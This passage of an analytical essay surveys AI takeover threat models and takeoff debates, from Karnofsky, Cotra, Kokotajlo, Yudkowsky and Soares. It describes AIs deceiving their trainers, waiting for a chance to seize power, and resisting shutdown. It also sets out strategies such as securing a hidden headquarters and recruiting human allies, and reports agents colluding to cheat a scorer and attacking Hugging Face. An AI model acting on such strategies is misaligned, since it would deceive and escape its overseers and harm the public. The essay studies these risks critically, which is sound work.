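Leaders of the companies nevertheless say the process has begun. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He has a commercial interest in AI's success, but he was arguing for a slower pace. His claim is also consistent with the measurements, because AI can do some of the research that makes better AI long before progress becomes self-reinforcing.

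The present figures, however, are little help in estimating *r*, because *r* determines what happens after AI has taken over nearly all the research. While people still do most of the work, a large *r* and a small one produce similarly modest speedups. The figures can show how quickly AI is moving toward doing nearly all the research. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising at anything like the rate of the past few months, researchers may observe *r* directly before they agree on an estimate of it.

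## Takeover by many human-level AIs

Davidson's compute-centric framework (CCF) treats AI as a workforce that grows until it can do everyone's job. In *Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, Scott Alexander describes a resulting world where people hand big parts of the economy to millions of nearly human-level AI assistants. He contrasts this with the sudden superintelligence that Yudkowsky expected. By 2022, Karnofsky and Cotra had each explained how such a workforce could take over the world.

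### Numbers instead of superintelligence

In June 2022 Karnofsky argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity without being much smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. He did not dispute Bostrom's version, in which one AI develops "cognitive superpowers" and uses them to invent weapons and outwit everybody, but he didn't think the danger depended on it. He assumed that around 2036 someone builds an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and then asked how many copies its owner could run.

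The answer is large because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Using Cotra's biological anchors, Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the owner spends as much computation on running copies as on training, the copies can work for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

in total. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to 1, and would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population.

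The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each AI was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which makes the population larger, but his figure for training compute was near the low end of her range, which makes it much smaller. The table shows his calculation repeated with some of her other figures.

| Training FLOP | FLOP per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
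|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky's example) | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 30 million |
| 10³² (Cotra's median for a short horizon) | 10¹⁵ | 3 billion |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (her median for a medium horizon) | 10¹⁵ | 1 trillion |

Karnofsky's population of AIs is so large because machine learning needs far more experience than a person does to learn a job. In Cotra's neural network anchors, training computation is the computation needed to run the model for one second, multiplied by the seconds of experience it trains on. The computation that trains an AI on 300 million years of experience could therefore also run it for 300 million years of work. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, from about 30 years of experience, its training computation would be enough to run only 30 copies for a year.

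A reader asked what would happen if the company had spent 99% of its money on training and had little left to run the AI. One reply was that investors would probably put up the same sum again once the AI proved transformative, and that computing power would soon be cheaper anyway. Another critic doubted that companies would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or have useful work for them outside a few industries. That is a good reason to expect a slower start, but the critic also found an AI takeover plausible with far fewer copies.

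### How the copies would gain money, hardware and allies

Karnofsky asked readers to assume that the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity and would work together. His follow-up, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, defends the first assumption, arguing that disaster is likely by default if the training methods of the time lead directly to powerful enough AI.

In his main scenario, people do most of the work of increasing the AIs' numbers and power. Companies run as many copies as they can because the copies make money, and they spend the profits on more hardware. The AIs also find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Over time, people put them in charge of business decisions, robots and perhaps military drones. A few AIs misbehave and get caught, but most of them wait, just as people who want a revolution mostly avoid small uprisings that are bound to fail.

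People could switch off the computers the AIs ran on, so Karnofsky thought the AIs would need what he called a headquarters, somewhere they could run servers and make plans without interference. They might use money or threats to recruit human allies who would rent the property for them, or they might deceive a company about what its own servers were doing. If AIs already operated enough military equipment, they might defend some territory openly or make a deal with a government. From their headquarters, they could build up their forces until people were afraid to attack.

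He also considered a world that allows very few human-level AIs. It would be full of chips on which an escaped AI could run copies of itself, which Carl Shulman called "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that could break into enough servers might start the same process with little competition.

Karnofsky compared the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming without knowing exactly what the aliens would do. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that AIs have no bodies. But it assumes that the AIs would all be on the same side, and it leaves out that people own the computers they run on.

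### Cotra's story of an ordinary training run

A month later, Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, told a story that included the motive. An imaginary company called Magma trains a model called Alex, which can do any research that a scientist could do from a desk. She made three assumptions:

- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can and don't stop at a dangerous level.
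- Existing training methods, scaled up and applied to harder tasks, are enough to produce an AI that can advance science on its own.
- Companies work hard to correct the misbehaviour they see from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

She wanted to know what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and concluded that one was more likely than not if all three assumptions held. She didn't claim that the first or third was true.

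Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then rewards it for doing well at many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions and giving business advice. Many of the rewards come from human judges. Since Magma wants Alex to do AI research, Alex has to understand how companies train AI, and it can easily work out that it is being trained too. It also learns a lot about what the judges like and what they fail to notice.

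Cotra argued that this kind of training rewards AIs for looking good to the judges, even when that means deceiving them. Suppose the judges are mistaken about 2% of questions and reward only the answers they believe. If Alex knows all the right answers, it earns 98% of the possible reward by always giving them and 100% by saying whatever the judges believe. She imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, when an AI that discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun would have earned more reward by not saying so. She called the general strategy "playing the training game".

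Better judges would shrink the 2% but wouldn't change which strategy came out ahead, since honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the training game. Magma could also set traps, situations where Alex seems able to cheat but loses reward if it does. That would teach Alex to work out when it might be in a trap. Cotra expected these measures to remove nearly all the misbehaviour that Magma could detect, including offensive speech and costly mistakes, which would give Magma good reason to think Alex was safe.

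Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of its AI, Alex, which do research much faster than people can. They design better chips, earn money to buy more of them, and improve their own software. Before long, Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge Alex's individual decisions, so they reward it according to crude signs such as rising profits.

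Eventually the copies become strong enough to take control of their own rewards, and could then give themselves the maximum forever. If Alex cares about something other than reward, it has much the same reason to get free of Magma. Cotra accepted that Alex might sincerely want to help people. But even a kind Alex would have to play the training game to score well, so in the laboratory it would look the same as an Alex with quite different goals. If Magma caught an early attempt to seize power and punished it, Alex might learn to wait for a better chance.

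This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with an account of how normal commercial training could produce it. The account assumes that training finds the strategy that earns the most reward. Some people had told Cotra that honesty might be simpler or more natural for a network to learn, so training might settle on it even if it earned slightly less reward. She wasn't persuaded, and thought it risky to count on training being inefficient in exactly the way that suits people. Nobody could test either view in 2022, because no model understood its situation well enough to play the training game as she described it.

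### The explosion that remained

Cotra's story keeps much of the older intelligence-explosion story. She described "explosive scientific and technological advancement", in which research produces more and better copies of Alex and those copies do more research. Decades of progress happen in months, and within a few years the technology to settle the galaxy exists. She also assumed that AI has barely changed the pace of research or economic growth before Alex arrives. Garfinkel had objected to this assumption in the brain-in-a-box scenario.

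She said she thought it more likely that AI would progress more slowly than in this scenario, that different models would specialise, and that companies would keep training models for years while people used them. She chose the simpler scenario partly because it was easier to explain, and partly because she thought there was a more than 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years, in which case something like this scenario could well happen. She believed her argument about the training game would mostly apply to slower scenarios too.

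That seems right for the training game, because judges make mistakes however fast AI progresses. The loss of control depends more on speed, because in the story people stop understanding what the copies are doing when everything changes so fast. If progress is slower, something else has to explain why people hand over control, such as the competition and complexity that Christiano described in 2019.

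Karnofsky's argument relies much less on rapid research. He expected the AIs' own work to cause "explosive growth in the number of AIs", but running his first 300 million copies takes only the same amount of computation as training the first one. In both accounts, human engineers bring Alex or its equivalent to human level through ordinary training. Recursive self-improvement then increases the AIs' numbers and speed, whereas in the older story it also made the first AI so intelligent.

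### Can one project still pull ahead?

Many people who gave up the old story also stopped believing that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that they had gone too far. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

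He argued from military history that a lead of 30 years has been enough for world domination since the Industrial Revolution. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when navies had iron-hulled steamships, and he thought that Germany in 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that size. Spying and leaks would not speed up as much, so a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold on to its lead.

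In January 2021 he withdrew the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is "decisive strategic advantage") explains that he had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time its rivals need to catch up.

If the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 new ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster and the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 secrets give it a lead of less than four months. At 100 times the old pace, the lead is 11 days. To stay three years ahead, the leader must also collect secrets ten or a hundred times as fast, which it can't do if most of its progress comes from ideas that everyone shares.

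Kokotajlo compared this to two cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If they accelerate identically and one starts three seconds earlier, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the time gap shrinks. The later calculation, in which two companies run software explosions six months apart, corresponds to the case without wind because it assumes that each company does all its own research. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much of the important research one company does and how much of it stays secret.

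Kokotajlo said that none of the commenters who criticized his original post had found this mistake, and that the corrected reasoning led to "something close to the opposite conclusion". But he still thought that a short lead could be decisive when progress was fast, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, but thought it implausible that a company would. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was picturing a company, already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the US government through lobbying and political campaigns rather than by force.

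### Seven scenarios sorted

By autumn 2021 there were so many takeover stories that Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, sorted seven of them by whether AI's abilities jump suddenly, whether one AI takes over or many, and what goals the AIs pursue. For goals, they separated AIs that faithfully pursue a badly chosen objective from AIs that come out of training with some other goal.

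| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Who takes over | What the AIs pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Yes | One AI | Either kind of wrong goal |
| Flash economy | Yes, over several months | Several AIs that divide up the world | Maximum production in each industry |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | No | Many AIs, gradually | Targets such as fewer reported crimes |
| Another alignment failure story | No | Many AIs | A world that looks good to the people judging it |
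| Production web | No | Many AIs | Maximum output, whatever people think of it |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | No | Many AIs | Goals that training produced by accident |
| Soft takeoff with a decisive advantage | No | One AI | Either kind of wrong goal |

Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, wrote the flash economy and the production web, and Christiano wrote the other three slow scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario in the last row. Only two of the seven scenarios include a jump, and one of those two ends with several AIs in charge.

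Clarke and Martin's follow-up later the same month made the more useful point that slow scenarios need extra assumptions. People lose in a fast scenario because they have no time to react, but in a slow one they have years in which AIs misbehave and researchers try to fix them. Writers who chose slow scenarios therefore had to explain why companies and governments would keep using dangerous AIs. The usual explanation is competition, so these writers had to assume stronger commercial or political pressure, or a less competent response, than a fast scenario requires.

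The slow scenarios also depend on alignment being difficult in a particular way. If quick fixes always worked, people would stay in control. If they never worked, there would be frequent accidents, and people might stop in time. The danger is greatest when fixes remove the visible problems but leave the AIs' goals wrong, which is also what Cotra expected at Magma.

A population of copies doesn't fit neatly into this classification. Alex is one model, but a million copies of it are working on different tasks. If the copies all act together, they amount to the single AI of the intelligence-explosion stories, but otherwise their number matters much less.

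### Would the copies work together?

Several readers doubted that the AIs would cooperate. One asked why AIs built by different companies for different purposes wouldn't disagree as much as people do. Another suggested that even a small difference in goals could stop two very powerful AIs from cooperating. One reply was that nobody knew, but that AIs from similar training might well have more in common with each other than with people. This argument is more convincing for copies of one model than for models from rival companies. Even identical copies may have conflicting aims if each wants a high reward for its own task.

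A large conspiracy is also hard to keep secret. Suppose each AI that hears about a plot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A plot with 700 members then has a 0.999⁷⁰⁰, or about 50%, chance of staying secret. With 10,000 members, the chance is less than one in 10,000. But copies of a model may not act independently. If one would keep quiet, perhaps nearly all would, and then a larger plot would be hardly more likely to be exposed than a small one.

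People would have AI on their side as well. Karnofsky considered the idea that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would balance each other, and replied that this doesn't help if the AIs collectively want something different from people and are willing to cooperate. His reply is correct, but it assumes that the AIs would unite against people, which is the point in dispute. If half of the 300 million copies were loyal, they could watch the other half, and the owners of the data centres would support them.

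The AIs would also have to fight over computing power. The figure of 300 million counts how many could run on all the computing power that trained the first model, and the company would mostly use that for paying work. A plot that secretly controlled 1% of it would have 3 million members. They would still be as numerous as an army, but they would run on machines that somebody else could turn off, and rival companies and governments would own most of the other machines.

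Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but noted that civil wars can start quickly once the rebels see an opportunity. A commenter pointed out that people take different sides in a civil war, while almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to resist. The commenter admitted that humanity's record of cooperating against global threats was imperfect.

Some evidence about how AIs coordinate came in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity evaluation began using an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published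 in August. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents, but the investigation is the better source.

The incident largely answers whether separate AI agents can organise themselves in large numbers without being asked, since they did so for days. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would try to take power. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept their cheating. They had all been set the same kind of task, so they started with a common aim, which AIs doing different jobs for different owners would lack.

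About 500 of the agents on the board stayed out of the attack, and a passage reproduced in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* shows one agent refusing because it considered the plan malicious. So the agents didn't behave like one mind, but the refusals didn't prevent the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and one commenter criticised the company for restricting their access too tightly.

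The agents' behaviour partly resembles Cotra's story, because they pursued a score in ways their developers plainly didn't want. But Alex would have taken care to look innocent, whereas these agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Her 2022 story suggests one way that could happen. If OpenAI trains its next agents not to do this and they stop, they may have learned either to respect the limits people set or to avoid leaving a record.

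## Researchers who kept the older view

Cotra and Karnofsky rebuilt the takeover story around large numbers of AIs, each roughly as capable as a person. Yudkowsky, Soares and several colleagues at MIRI still expected AI to pass human level too quickly for a large population of such AIs to matter much. But by 2021 self-improvement was no longer their main reason for expecting such rapid progress.

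### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky had a series of chat conversations moderated by Soares. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on recursive self-improvement in his 2008 debate with Hanson. He called it a powerful abstraction, but said abstractions get messier when applied to the real world. He suspected that Yudkowsky was now making the same mistake with "consequentialism", or choosing actions by their expected results. In both cases, Yudkowsky's argument went from AIs with little of this quality to AIs with a great deal of it, with hardly any time in between for people to learn and prepare.

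Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake in 2008, but said that his argument about self-improvement was still correct and that other things had happened first. His mistake, he said, was to concentrate on an interesting way for AI to become powerful and miss a boring one, which was to use thousands of chips. He compared himself to a company founder who worries about serving a million users and then fails because he can't hire enough programmers, even though his ideas about serving a million users may be sound.

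Ngo replied that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast is also assuming that nothing else will make it irrelevant. He said that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less sure that self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise could well come before AGI, but he objected to counting on one that would help in a particular way. He compared this to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matches.

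Ngo was right about forecasting, but the surprising developments since 2008 were hardly reassuring, because AI had become capable sooner and by simpler means than Hanson's arguments suggested. Yudkowsky had already concluded from DeepMind's Go programs in 2017 that something resembling foom could happen without any self-improvement.

He also told Ngo that people had misread the old argument. He had meant self-improvement to explain how AGI would go far beyond human level, not how AI would reach that level. He still believed this, and said that if people lose control of a smart enough AGI, "it will FOOM". In his account, the explosion now came after the decisive failure. This fits Bostrom's version of the story less well, because Bostrom's seed AI starts improving itself before it reaches human level.

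### Is there a long middle period?

Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism comes from the theory of expected utility. An agent gives each possible outcome a value *u* and a probability *p*, and picks the plan with the highest total

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃ + …

An agent whose choices don't fit any consistent way of weighing outcomes can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink she prefers. After three swaps she has her original drink and three fewer pennies. Yudkowsky thought that any AI trained until it could solve many new problems would come to weigh outcomes and plan in a roughly consistent way, whether or not it described its own thinking in those terms.

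Ngo asked what surprising predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky offered ordinary ones, such as that people who want money will look for ways around a rule that stops them making it. Ngo thought these were too easy to produce in hindsight. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from. He said that people who refused to draw conclusions from them would use some other theory without admitting it.

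If planning, persistence and broad competence develop together, takeoff may not include a long period between shallow AI and dangerous AI in which AI is very useful but still safe to study. Much of Ngo's hope depended on such a period, but Soares suggested that Yudkowsky was fairly confident people would not pass through it slowly.

Yudkowsky did not rule out a long middle period, and said he would have no right to complain if one happened. In November he added that he would be very pleasantly surprised if people spent five years with systems that could dramatically raise world output and actually used them to do so. He was firmer about one task, making two strawberries identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level and putting them on a plate. He expected that the first AI able to invent the technology for this would also be able to end the world.

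Ngo forecast a continuous takeoff in which AI automates more and more tasks. According to Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, he thought the danger came mainly from AI trained on open-ended goals in rich environments, and that such training would be hard because feedback from the real world is slow. He expected that in the meantime, narrower systems would misbehave visibly enough to persuade the United States and China to act. Yudkowsky thought governments would most likely prepare for AGI about as badly as they had for the 2007 mortgage crisis.

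In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars became a commercial product. He later weakened this to a very tentative guess. The guess was wrong, since Waymo now sells driverless rides in several American cities. When Ngo asked which impressive technology might come first, Yudkowsky suggested anime companions that could hold humanlike conversations, and xAI released one in 2025. Neither outcome is strong evidence about takeoff, but the first is at least slight evidence against his expectation that the world would end before AI had time to spread.

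### AGI Ruin

On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 claims about why he expected AGI to kill everybody. The most important is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn a lot from weaker systems, he wrote, but once an AI can kill everyone, a serious enough mistake leaves nobody to correct it.

He gave five examples of an AI at this dangerous level. One is allowed to build molecular machinery, and another gets onto the internet and pays someone to build it. A third hacks enough computers to create an AI smarter than itself, a fourth can manipulate people as if they were machines, and a fifth improves itself until it can do one of the other four. Self-improvement is therefore one of several routes to catastrophe.

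The first critical try doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. However gradually AI goes from harmless to lethal, some system will be the first that could kill everyone. It is hard to know how much that system will differ from the ones people have already tested.

Yudkowsky thought the alignment problems of advanced AI would differ a lot from those of earlier systems. He took deception as an example. An AI must be fairly advanced to deliberately look more aligned than it is. If nothing else is known, one might guess that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which alignment problems appear, so about half of them would show up only after AIs had begun to fake good behaviour. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to foresee them, create them in a realistic form, and find solutions that still worked later.

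He also expected many problems to arrive together, again citing human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to have descendants, and for about the first 40,000 years of what he called a 50,000-year Cro-Magnon takeoff, their behaviour mostly served that end. An observer checking human "alignment" during that time would have found little to worry about. Then farming, technology and contraception came in the last 10,000 years, and people's behaviour stopped serving that end in many ways at once.

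*AGI Ruin* relies even less on one system staying ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky guessed that five more groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. He also argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would probably cooperate with one another but not with humanity. He thought a big lead mattered mostly for survival, because a careful developer would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he said he didn't advocate this. The people trying to prevent a catastrophe would therefore need the decisive strategic advantage that makes the first AI so dangerous in Bostrom's story.

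### The sharp left turn

Later that month, Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* focused on the part of this argument he considered most neglected. He expected some team to build an AI that suddenly begins to do well far outside its training, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need practice in each field, just as humans learned to build rockets without evolution selecting them for it. He expected that its good behaviour would not carry over in the same way, and he called this a "sharp left turn".

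He illustrated it with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its AIs learn to pursue goals described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes much more general. It still reasons accurately, but it no longer accepts shutdown, because it can now see that being switched off would stop it from achieving its aims.

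Soares explained the difference with what he called an attractor well. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans, because those lessons work almost everywhere. A system that gets near this well tends to slide further in. But good planning serves almost any goal equally well, so nothing comparable pulls the system towards the goals its developers intended. *AGI Ruin* makes a similar argument. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it may not correct a slightly wrong goal, because an AI with that goal may still do everything right in training.

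In a note, Soares said he was not talking about recursive self-improvement. He called it one way an AI's capabilities could jump, but pointed out that humans had left other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. His argument therefore keeps the jump from the older story but gives it a different cause. It also depends on one AI becoming strong enough to threaten the whole world more or less by itself, a part of the older story that *AGI Ruin* does not strictly require.

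It is hard to say what would count against this view. Soares wrote that good answers to moral questions were little evidence either way, because he expected systems to improve on such tests before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, but he didn't name the levels and only hoped to recognise them. He admitted that most of the early warning he expected had already arrived, so sceptics would probably stay unconvinced until it was too late. Steady progress over the next four years is some evidence against him, but nobody can say how much without knowing which levels he meant.

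Rob Bensinger, who helped write the essay, expected a similar speed a year later. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he wrote that AGI capable of science and engineering would probably far outperform people "immediately (or very quickly)".

### What Christiano and DeepMind's researchers accepted

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* that June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed with much of it, including that AI might go from having a large effect on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, perhaps even months, and that experts might never agree on a warning beforehand.

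But he still expected AI to get better at research gradually, so he saw no crucial point at which it becomes smart enough to improve itself. Before any AI could defeat humanity with molecular machines, he thought, other AIs would either have killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research, including alignment research. He also complained that Yudkowsky conflated having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything useful from earlier failures.

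That complaint is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky had said that people could learn from weaker systems. But it does identify a problem with his conclusion. Near-certain extinction follows only if what people learn beforehand is almost useless, and that is much harder to show than the existence of a critical try.

DeepMind's alignment researchers also took the list seriously. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collects the team's posts on the subject, including one from 12 August in which eight members gave their opinions on Yudkowsky's claims. They mostly agreed that AI won't stop at human level and that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. They disagreed much more about the claims closest to the takeoff debate. The table gives the comments that some of the eight wrote.

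| Claim in *AGI Ruin* | Overall response | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will not stop at human level | Among the most accepted | Two agreed, one of them without accepting that progress would be discontinuous |
| 12. High intelligence is a drastic change from lower intelligence | Neither among the most accepted nor the most disputed | One mostly disagreed, because a sharp left turn seemed unlikely |
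| 13. Many problems appear only above some level of intelligence | Among the most disputed | One mostly agreed, one was unsure, one mostly disagreed |
| 15. Fast gains break many safeguards at once | Among the most disputed | One agreed, two mostly agreed, one was unsure |
| 21. Capabilities generalise further than alignment | Among the most disputed | One agreed, one mostly agreed |
| 22. Intelligence has a simple core and alignment does not | Among the most disputed | One mostly agreed, one was unsure |

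Several of these people accepted that AI progress would be fast but not that it would come in a sudden jump. One thought that AI development and the world would both get "very crazy very fast" after human-level AI, and another pointed out that fast progress need not be discontinuous. The team listed the question of whether capabilities would increase smoothly among the main sources of its disagreements. This was a small group at one company, and some members answered from short summaries of the claims instead of the originals. The group also warned that members could agree with a claim without accepting how much it added to the risk.

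In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*, members of the same team then examined Soares's argument. According to Longterm Wiki, they distinguished how an AI's abilities spread to new situations from how its goals do. *What is the "sharp left turn"?* lists the scenario's three main claims: an AI's capabilities extend to many fields, alignment methods that used to work stop working during this change, and people can't intervene to prevent the change or to align the AI as it happens.

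The DeepMind researchers treated a discrete jump as optional, so a left turn in their sense could be gradual. But a gradual left turn, like the slow scenarios Clarke and Martin sorted, needs an explanation of why people fail to intervene in time.

### Is evolution a good model for training?

Both *AGI Ruin* and Soares's essay rely heavily on the history of human intelligence, as Yudkowsky had when he discussed chimpanzees in his reply to Christiano. Ngo had already questioned the comparison in 2021, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Christiano had pointed out that evolution did not select chimpanzees for technology, and Ngo gave a reason, which was that they had no culture in which knowledge could build up. Once humans had such a culture, the same general intelligence became far more useful. AIs learn from human language and culture from the start, so later systems can't make that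 gain again.

Quintin Pope developed this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). People learn an enormous amount in a lifetime, but for most of the past nearly all of it was lost when they died, because evolution could pass on only what was in the genes. When people began to teach one another on a large scale, they removed this bottleneck, and their abilities grew rapidly. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because training changes the network directly and the next system can learn from the same data. Pope still thought a fast takeoff was possible, for instance if AIs took over AI research, but he didn't think human history was a reason to expect one.

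Christiano had a different objection to the comparison. Evolution had no intentions, whereas developers can see how an AI behaves and adjust its training. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy, and that if careful breeders had selected people for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, modern people would quite likely have both qualities.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to this criticism in *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025). He agreed that training an AI is not much like evolving a human, but thought that human history was still a warning. With basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons, and no outside intelligence gave them bigger brains or better training data. They did it by producing ideas, keeping the ones that made sense, and building on them without limit. Language models, by contrast,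 had improved because people gave them more layers, more data and new training methods.

Byrnes saw the sharp left turn as the change from AI that depends on people in this way to AI that can keep learning by itself. He distinguished this change from making models larger and from AI doing AI research. He argued that it had not started, so the good behaviour of existing models couldn't show how AI would behave afterwards. He guessed that the change would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and that people would waste the time.

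This reply saves the sharp left turn from Pope's objection by making the turn much less abrupt. It also depends on Byrnes's view that the training methods of early 2025 could not produce open-ended learning. By July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face could spend days building up shared knowledge on a message board, though this was still far less than what a scientific community does when it corrects its own textbooks.

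A commenter under the post thought gradual progress would make alignment easier. If each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should usually work on the next. If AI had to become 100 times as capable to go from harmless to lethal, that would take about 48 steps of 10%, and developers could check their methods after each one. But small steps are safe only if the checks work. If each step had a 2% chance of spoiling the AI's goals without anyone noticing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%. So a gradual path is much safer than a jump if developers can see failures, but it loses much of that advantage if AIs learn to hide them.

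### Where the defenders stood by 2025

Kokotajlo ended up between the two camps. He kept the recursive self-improvement that Soares had set aside, but didn't need the sudden jump in generality that Soares expected. *AI 2027* (April 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, describes a future in which AI makes research on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September 2027. Each generation of AI helps to build the next inside a single leading company. The company finds evidence that its AI is misaligned and has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the resulting AIs kill nearly everyone. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is compatible with the 50% figure but leaves very little time to reach the later ones.

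Yudkowsky and Soares made their fullest case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that nobody can choose exactly what an AI will want, because developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece. They also argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, though they don't claim to know when or how. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and manipulates people for some time before it becomes superintelligent.

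The book describes the first critical try as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it is strong enough. Engineers have to develop their methods before the gap but depend on them after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but often can't repair after launch.

Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it no longer argued for an intelligence explosion but still depended on one. If AI improves gradually, she thought, people get many chances to learn, and the gap looks less impossible to cross. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that a fast takeoff would make things worse but that the book's case doesn't depend on one.

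Harms is right that a gap remains in a slow takeoff. A space probe can't be repaired after launch, whether its designers spent one year on it or ten. But engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, usually because they learned what they needed from similar missions and tests. A gradual takeoff would provide far more of that experience than a sudden one. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore argue that the danger is serious without assuming a fast or discontinuous takeoff. To argue that everyone will almost certainly die, they need either a jump that makes the earlier experience irrelevant or some other reason to think people will learn very little from it.
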